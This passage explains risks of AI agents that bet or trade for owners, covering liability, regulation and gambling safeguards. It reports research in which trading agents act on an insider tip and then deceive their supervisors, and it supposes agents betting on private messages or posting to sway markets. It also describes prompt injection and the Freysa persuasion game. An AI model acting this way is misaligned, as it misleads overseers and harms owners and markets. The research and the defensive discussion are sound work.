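In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade, and a third made the decision and reported it. The rates may have been higher because the tip reached the third agent as part of the second agent's recommendation, and so looked like ordinary analysis. Some developers divide trading agents into teams like this to improve their decisions, and these results are a reason to check how the division affects the agents' honesty.

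The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models in today's commercial agents. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the newest closed models. When Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none about trading, the rate of sustained deception fell from 62% to 15% in teams and from 31% to 6% for single agents.

Manabat points out that the researchers designed these scenarios to provoke misconduct, and knew of no real case of an AI system committing insider trading as of May 2026. But real cases would be harder to find, because an ordinary supervisor sees only a successful trade with a plausible explanation. The researchers had planted the tip, so they knew which trade to examine.

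### The agent that reads its owner's messages

This problem can also arise in sports betting, without any pressure from a manager. Suppose a club physiotherapist uses an AI assistant that can read messages and place bets. A colleague writes that the goalkeeper will miss Saturday's match and that the news is confidential. The market price implies a 60% chance that the team will win, but without the goalkeeper the true chance is 50%. A "No" contract therefore costs 40 cents and is worth 50. Under the Kelly formula, the assistant would stake a sixth of the bankroll on it.

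An agent told to find the bets with the largest edge will favour bets based on such a message, because the edge is largest when the agent has information that the odds don't reflect. The physiotherapist may never have wanted the bet and may learn of it only when the club's investigators call. This example is hypothetical, but ClawHub's betting skill, for instance, works inside a general-purpose assistant that the user may have connected to private messages.

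Telling the agent in its prompt to ignore confidential information helps only if the model recognises the information and follows the instruction. A better safeguard is to run the betting agent separately, with access to public sources only. The agent should also save the sources it read before each bet, so that the owner can later show where an estimate came from. Confidential information can also leak out through AI tools. Manabat cites research in which 38% of employees said they had shared sensitive work information with them.

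People already appear to be using secret information to bet on prediction markets. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, reports that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, found 152 accounts that had made long-shot bets on military events, won 97.2% of the time and collected $8 million. If the group selected accounts partly because they had won, the win rate overstates how much the bettors knew, but arrests in some other cases make the suspicion plausible.

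The group also saw large traders and bots copying suspicious bets. Two copycats staked $200,000 and $100,000 after one account bet on American military action in Iran. Nobody has shown that these bots were language-model agents, but an agent that follows successful accounts could do the same. Its owner would then be trading on stolen information the owner had never seen.

### Match-fixing and outcomes a bettor can influence

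In April 2024 the NBA banned the basketball player Jontay Porter for life. The league found that Porter had told a bettor about his health and had left a game after about three minutes, claiming to be ill, so that bets on his poor performance would win. One bettor had staked $80,000 to win $1.1 million. The sportsbook found the bet suspicious and did not pay. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows how quickly sharing inside information about an injury can lead to fixing a result.

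Honest agents are more likely to lose money to match-fixing than to take part in it. When a match is fixed, the price appears to move for no reason, and an agent that relies on its own forecast will bet against the move. Suppose an agent earns an average of 3% on honest matches and loses its whole stake whenever it bets against someone who has fixed the result. It will lose money overall if more than about one in 34 of its bets is against a fixer. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping the agent out of minor matches, where players earn little and few people are watching, and by having it stop betting when a price moves sharply without public news.

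A bettor can influence the outcome of some markets without corrupting a player. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet on him saying. An agent that can post or send email for its owner could affect similar markets, such as one on how often the owner will post that week. If told only to maximise profit, the agent might treat posting as the easiest way to win. There is no known case of this, but an owner can rule it out by excluding every market whose result the owner, the owner's employer or the agent could affect.

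### False data, hostile text and stolen credentials

Someone who wants an agent's money can mislead the agent or bypass it. The simplest way to mislead it is with false data. If a website carries an invented report that a star player is injured, the agent may lower its estimate of the team's chances and bet against the team. The bet will look most profitable when the report is false, because the market price has not moved. An agent should therefore look for a second source when seemingly major news has barely moved the price.

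Hostile text contains instructions aimed at the model instead of information for it. Developers call this kind of attack prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of words, and can't always tell which to obey. Better models resist it more often, but an owner can't count on that, so hard limits such as a maximum stake and a list of permitted markets matter more.

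Someone who steals an agent's credentials can give it orders directly, however good its model is. AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets and controls a wallet, lost 55.5 ether (then worth about $106,000) this way on 18 March 2025. Its maintainer said that an attacker had got into the agent's control panel and used it to order transfers. The attacker apparently did not trick the model, so a better model would not have prevented the loss.

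A different agent, Freysa, did lose money through persuasion. In November 2024, its makers set up a public game in which the agent guarded a prize it was instructed never to release. Players paid to send it messages, and the 482nd attempt won the prize of about 13 ether, then worth roughly $47,000. This was a contest rather than a theft, but it showed that a written prohibition could fail if enough people tried to get around it.

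Both agents held crypto that they could send irreversibly to anyone, and neither case involved sports bets. Bookmakers usually pay withdrawals only to the customer's own bank account or card, which makes direct theft harder. A thief with the login could still waste the balance on bad bets, and the bookmaker would have little reason to refund those bets.

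## Who is responsible for an agent's bets

An owner can pursue a thief who wastes an agent's balance, but more often the agent itself makes the mistake. Suppose an owner tells an agent to bet against the home team on a prediction market, and the agent mixes up the sides and buys 100 Yes contracts at 53 cents. The home team loses, and the account is down about $55 including the fee. The owner, the maker of the agent, the company behind its language model, the broker and the exchange all had a part in that bet.

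### One mistaken bet, party by party

The trade binds the owner. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, but here the owner's own software made the mistake. A human agent who ignored an instruction might have to compensate the owner, but Ruppert points out in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents are not people and that software cannot owe anyone money.

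If an agent confuses Yes with No, its maker is the obvious party to blame. But if the owner installed free software, the licence probably disclaims any warranty, and there may be no company to sue. A paying customer has a better chance of a successful claim, especially if the maker advertised more than the product delivered. The maker might also count as an investment adviser, with a legal duty to act in the client's interest. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a share-trading agent gives investment advice and, if it does, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm licensing the technology. For contracts on Kalshi, the equivalent question is whether the maker is a "commodity trading advisor".

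The model company is less directly involved in the bet. Its terms usually disclaim accuracy, and it can argue that the program around the model should have translated "against the home team" into the right order. Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats in the US House of Representatives, wrote in June that AI firms have so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework". A company that sells both the model and the agent would find it harder to avoid responsibility.

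Brokers put the risk on the customer. Robinhood does not yet let agents trade event contracts, but under its terms for other trades, customers "assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. It does not supervise or audit outside agents. If a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve the dispute, but Robinhood does not promise a refund.

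A broker cannot escape all its duties by contract, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the act or its rules. A stockbroker still has to seek the best available price, keep records and apply risk limits. These duties don't help a customer whose agent places a wrong-side order, because the broker would have carried out that order correctly. The duty to recommend only what is in the customer's best interest probably doesn't help either, because a broker that only passes on an order from the customer's own agent hasn't recommended anything. That defence is weaker for the agents Robinhood built into its app in September, because Robinhood supplies those agents itself.

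An exchange has to run an orderly market and settle contracts by their terms, but it doesn't have to judge whether an order is sensible. The trader on the other side of an agent's mistaken bet also did nothing wrong, and canceling the trade would take away their winnings. A bookmaker is in a similar position, but it may have grounds to refuse a payout if its rules ban automated betting.

Under current rules, the owner will therefore usually bear the whole $55. The main exception is when the maker of a commercial product promised something it did not deliver.

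Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent breaks a market's rules, because some offences, such as spoofing under American commodities law, depend on a person's state of mind. If an agent cancels orders on its own and the owner knew nothing, a prosecutor may struggle to prove intent. An owner who saw the pattern and let it continue would have a much weaker defence.

### Rules for firms that trade by computer

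Regulators have long required professional firms to control their trading software. The main American rule is the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to a stock market. According to Mondaq's summary, these firms must have controls for mistaken and duplicate orders, and for orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The limits apply to each customer as well as to the firm. The firm must manage the controls itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

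The European Union's version is a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, for investment firms that trade by algorithm. It is more detailed about what the software must do:

- Before an order goes out, the firm's system must check its price, value and volume against limits. It must also limit how many messages the firm sends to the exchange.
- If a strategy trades repeatedly, the system must shut it off after a set number of trades until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
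- The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality".
- Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts arriving within five seconds of the event.

The kill function does more than Robinhood's option to disconnect an agent, which may leave open the orders already sent. The repeated-trade limit would also suit a betting agent because it stops the agent until a person has looked at it.

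### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, showed on 1 August 2012 what happens without such controls. According to the SEC's order, the trouble began with a function in its order router that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

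In 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders reaching the eighth server switched that function on again. Without a working counter, the function kept buying and selling after the customers' orders were complete. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that the router sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, when customers had placed 212.

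Knight traded more than 397 million shares during the failure, according to Investment Executive. By the end, it held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had bet about $3.15 billion that shares in 74 others would fall, according to the order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost over $460 million closing these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the failure. A group of investors rescued the firm from bankruptcy.

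Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight also had a tool for monitoring risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the firm had not linked it to order entry, so orders continued after the firm passed its capital limits. An agent's owner who gets an alert for every trade but has no automatic stop has the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

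Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was under 3% of what the failure had cost, so the firm already had a far larger reason than the fine to fix its controls, but it had apparently not recognised the danger.

### Small, valid, bad orders

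These controls would catch some of an agent's mistakes. A check for duplicates might stop an agent from resending an order after it loses its connection, and a size limit would stop a stake with an extra zero. The order for 100 Yes contracts would pass every check, because its price and size were normal and the account had enough money. The broker never saw the instruction, which is the only evidence that the order was a mistake.

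An agent can also lose money for months without setting off an alarm. If it places nine $20 bets a day and loses an average of 5% of each stake, it loses $270 a month. The only limit it ever reaches may be the broker's credit limit, which stops it from spending money the account doesn't have.

According to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*, the market access rule is meant to stop brokers from endangering their own finances, other firms and the market. A private customer who loses $270 endangers none of these. The customer is also not an investment firm under RTS 6, and an ordinary sports bet is not a financial instrument in the EU.

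Neither rule covers contracts on Kalshi, because they are not shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American prediction markets, and since 2021 it has required exchanges to check electronic orders before executing them. Those checks are also meant to prevent market disruption, so an owner who wants protection from ordinary bad bets has to set tighter limits, such as a cap on total losses.

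### The House letter and the regulators' response

Brokers quickly began allowing AI agents to trade. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists launches by Public on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. The published copy has seven names, but the press release from Rep. Bill Foster's office lists eight, adding Brittany Pettersen.

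Foster and Sherman's most important question was whether a broker's duties change when a customer brings an outside agent. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, what liability the developer has, and whether the SEC had required order limits, approvals or transaction logs. They asked about herding, false information and prompt injection, all of which can affect betting agents too. Their last question was whether Congress needs to change the law.

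No public reply seems to have appeared. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) had found none by 13 August, and noted that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or never. On 23 October the SEC (2026) announced its priorities for inspecting firms in the coming year. They include brokers' supervision and emerging technologies such as "super intelligence", but the announcement does not mention customers' agents.

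SEC chairman Paul Atkins had already given a partial answer in a speech in May. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps* quotes him as saying that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". That fairly clearly makes a broker responsible for an agent it builds. But elmerdata.ai argues that it is unclear who deployed the tool if the broker supplies the account, another company supplies the model and the customer connects them.

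FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, has said more about agents, but mostly about those that brokers use in their own business. The *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report warns that agents may act beyond their user's intended authority and that their reasoning can be hard to trace afterward. It suggests that firms consider tracking agents' actions, restricting what they can do and deciding where a person should step in. It reminds firms that FINRA's existing rules, including the duty to supervise, apply whatever technology they use. Ruppert, a FINRA executive, followed in January 2026 with a post that creates no new legal requirements but describes six kinds of agent, including ones that devise strategies and execute trades.

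FINRA became stricter in its 2027 report. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The suggested safeguards include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. Brokers would then keep their own agents away from trading systems while inviting customers to connect agents that trade. These positions can be consistent, because a broker's agent could affect thousands of accounts and a customer's agent only one, but a customer usually has far fewer people to watch the agent.

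The discussion at the CFTC has been more open but has not produced a rule on agents. A task force on AI, crypto and prediction markets began work in March 2026, and in September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public forums. One session of the 28 October forum covered which requirements apply when an agent acts for a trader. CFTC Chairman Michael Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that puts its owner's cryptocurrency to work and asked who would be accountable for such software, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and invited comments from the industry.

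A CFTC proposal of 8 December could matter more to owners, though it is not specifically about AI. Many people trade on prediction markets without a broker. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges* that the plan would add a registered broker to these trades and make exchanges liable for marketing by third parties. If the CFTC adopts it, an owner whose agent trades directly on an exchange would have another regulated company to complain to. An exchange might also be held responsible if a partner falsely promises profits when advertising an agent.

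### Who regulates a sports contract

State gambling law covers a bet on an NFL game at FanDuel's sportsbook, but the CFTC claims authority over a contract on the same game at Kalshi. In October 2026 the agency proposed rules stating that it has "exclusive jurisdiction" over contracts on sport, politics and culture, and that states cannot regulate them, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. In June it had proposed how it would judge whether a contract is in the public interest (PYMNTS, *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What’s Allowed on Prediction Markets*, 2026).

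Several states say that these contracts are sports bets and need a state licence. Federal judges have disagreed with each other about whether states can act against Kalshi. In 2025 a court in New Jersey blocked that state from doing so, while one in Maryland refused to block Maryland. Critics can also cite the CFTC's own rules. A commentator quoted by Securities Docket in October 2025 noted that they bar event contracts related to "gaming", which people had long taken to include bets on football.

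The dispute affects what protection an owner gets. FanDuel requires its Massachusetts customers to be at least 21, while Kalshi accepts customers at 18. A state can make its sportsbooks refuse everyone on its self-exclusion list, but if the CFTC is right, it may not be able to make Kalshi do the same. An agent that compares prices could move a bet between a sportsbook and Kalshi to gain two cents, and the owner might not notice that the safeguards had changed.

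### What gambling regulators say about automated betting

Neither Britain's Gambling Commission nor any American state regulator seems to have published a rule specifically for AI agents that bet for customers. Automated betting is not illegal in itself in Britain, and Betfair, which the Commission licenses, has long offered an official interface for customers' programs. Whether a customer may use software therefore depends mainly on the betting company's terms.

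The Commission is stricter about casino games. It banned autoplay, which runs a game repeatedly without the player pressing a button, for online slots in 2021 and for other online casino games in January 2025. Customers must now start each game themselves. The ban does not cover sports betting, which is slower, but an agent that bets on every point of a tennis match would come close to what the Commission was trying to prevent.

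American states have rules against betting through someone else. New Jersey, for example, requires online gambling customers to acknowledge that they may not let "any other person" use their account. An AI agent is not a person, so a literal reading would allow an agent to use the account. A regulator could argue that the rule is meant to ensure that the customer who passed the checks places the bets. It is similarly unclear whether FanDuel's ban on "agents or proxies" in Massachusetts covers AI agents, and a regulator could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

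### Age checks, limits and exclusion

Most protections against gambling harm assume that a person is at the screen. Some still work when software places the bets, because the betting company applies them to the account.

| Safeguard | What still works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Age check | The owner has to prove their age to open an account | A child who can send messages to the agent can bet through it |
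| Deposit limit | The company blocks further deposits, whoever requests them | An agent with accounts at several companies can reach every limit |
| Self-exclusion | Licensed companies close the owner's accounts | The agent can carry on at sites outside the scheme |
| Reminders and pauses | A forced break stops the agent too | Software can dismiss a reminder that the owner never sees |
| Monitoring for signs of harm | The company still sees deposits and losses | Betting at 3 a.m. reveals little about an owner who is asleep |

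A British customer with a limit of £100 a week at each of six bookmakers can deposit £600 a week through an agent with accounts at all six. Doing this by hand means opening six apps, which gives the customer some time to reconsider. Britain requires bookmakers to wait at least 24 hours before raising a customer's limit. An owner can have the agent's software apply the same delay to increases in its own loss cap, so that nobody can raise the cap on impulse after losing.

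Self-exclusion is the most serious case, because people use it when they no longer trust themselves to stop. GAMSTOP, Britain's national scheme, lets people exclude themselves from all online gambling companies with a British licence for between six months and five years. It can't block bets made on a blockchain from a crypto wallet, which is how the ClawHub betting skill works, so someone who had joined GAMSTOP could still ask the assistant for a bet. Makers of agents could ask about self-exclusion during setup, but a person determined to bet could lie. A safer design would let the owner lock all betting for a fixed period that neither the owner nor the model could end early.

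In Britain, bookmakers must also monitor customers' spending, time spent and patterns of play, and act on strong signs of harm. An agent makes these signs less reliable. It might bet 50 times overnight for an owner who has no gambling problem, or place evenly sized bets for one who is depositing rent money. Deposits are probably the best remaining sign, since the money still comes from the owner.

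Agents might help some gamblers. Ordinary code with a fixed stake does not chase losses, and an owner who checks the account once a week has fewer chances to bet on impulse. But the owner can still raise the budget after a loss, and an agent can keep betting while the owner sleeps. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### Is a betting agent "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act does not classify betting agents in general as high-risk, although some vendors claim it does. High-risk systems are subject to duties on testing, records and human oversight. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or a safety component of one, or if its use is listed in Annex III.

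Annex III of the EU AI Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It does not mention gambling, betting or trading. The nearest entry, under essential services, is AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. A bookmaker's system for deciding which customers may bet on credit could fall under it, but an agent that chooses football bets does not.

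Other parts of the act may still apply. Article 5 bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. A product designed to push people in debt to bet more might break this ban. The company that provides a general-purpose language model must document it and, if it is among the most powerful models, address serious risks, but these duties don't make the company responsible for an individual losing bet. An owner who uses an agent purely for personal betting has no duties as a "deployer", the act's term for whoever uses an AI system.

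The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they pose a comparable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Gambling does not fit easily into any of those areas, so national gambling law will probably remain more important for betting agents in Europe.

### Are existing duties enough?

Atkins has argued for relying on existing duties. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* says his May speech rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime and used the SEC's handling of electronic trading in the late 1990s as the model. Brokers already have to supervise their business, sellers may not mislead customers, and manipulation is illegal whatever tool a trader uses. A rule written for today's agents could also be out of date within a year.

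In 2023 the SEC proposed a broader rule on conflicts of interest in the predictive technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. Isaac, Klass and Rogers report in *Evolving Regulatory Oversight For AI And Asset Management* that the industry criticised the definitions as vague and so broad that they would cover activities unrelated to the SEC's concerns, and argued that existing rules could deal with the problem. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025. Foster and Sherman want the SEC to return to the subject. However, a rule about conflicts of interest would not have prevented the wrong-side bet, because that bet benefited neither the broker nor the maker.

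Supporters of new rules can reply that existing duties apply to regulated firms, while agents let unregulated firms make the decisions. The customer accepts all the risk but can't inspect the model, and may not know when its maker replaces it with a new version. Senator Warner (2026) asked the US Treasury in June to bring the parties together, arguing that the lack of clarity about financial agents puts customers at risk and holds back innovation. Self-exclusion is another reason for new rules, because leaving every choice to the owner works poorly for owners who have asked for help to stop gambling.

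Making someone else pay for losing bets would not work. Suppose 100 owners each have an agent stake $50 at odds of 1.90, and half of them win. The winners make $2,250 in total. If the agents' makers refunded the losers' $2,500, owners as a group could not lose, and everyone would have a reason to bet as much as possible. A maker could reasonably be liable for bets that contradict a clear instruction, such as buying Yes when the owner said No. To prove it, the owner would need a record of both the instruction and the order.

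The best new rules would therefore be narrow. A regulator could require any broker, bookmaker or exchange that allows agents to keep such records, offer a cap on total losses that the agent cannot change, and provide a stop control that also cancels open orders. Large firms already have to do much of this for their own trading, so the methods exist. Self-exclusion could apply to every betting account in a person's name, including those on prediction markets. The cost would be small for companies the size of Robinhood or FanDuel, though strict rules could push some owners towards unregulated crypto sites.

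Under these rules, the owner would still bear the loss from an ordinary bad forecast, as with any other bet. The rules would help most with mistakes like the one on the home team, where the agent did something its owner had not asked for.
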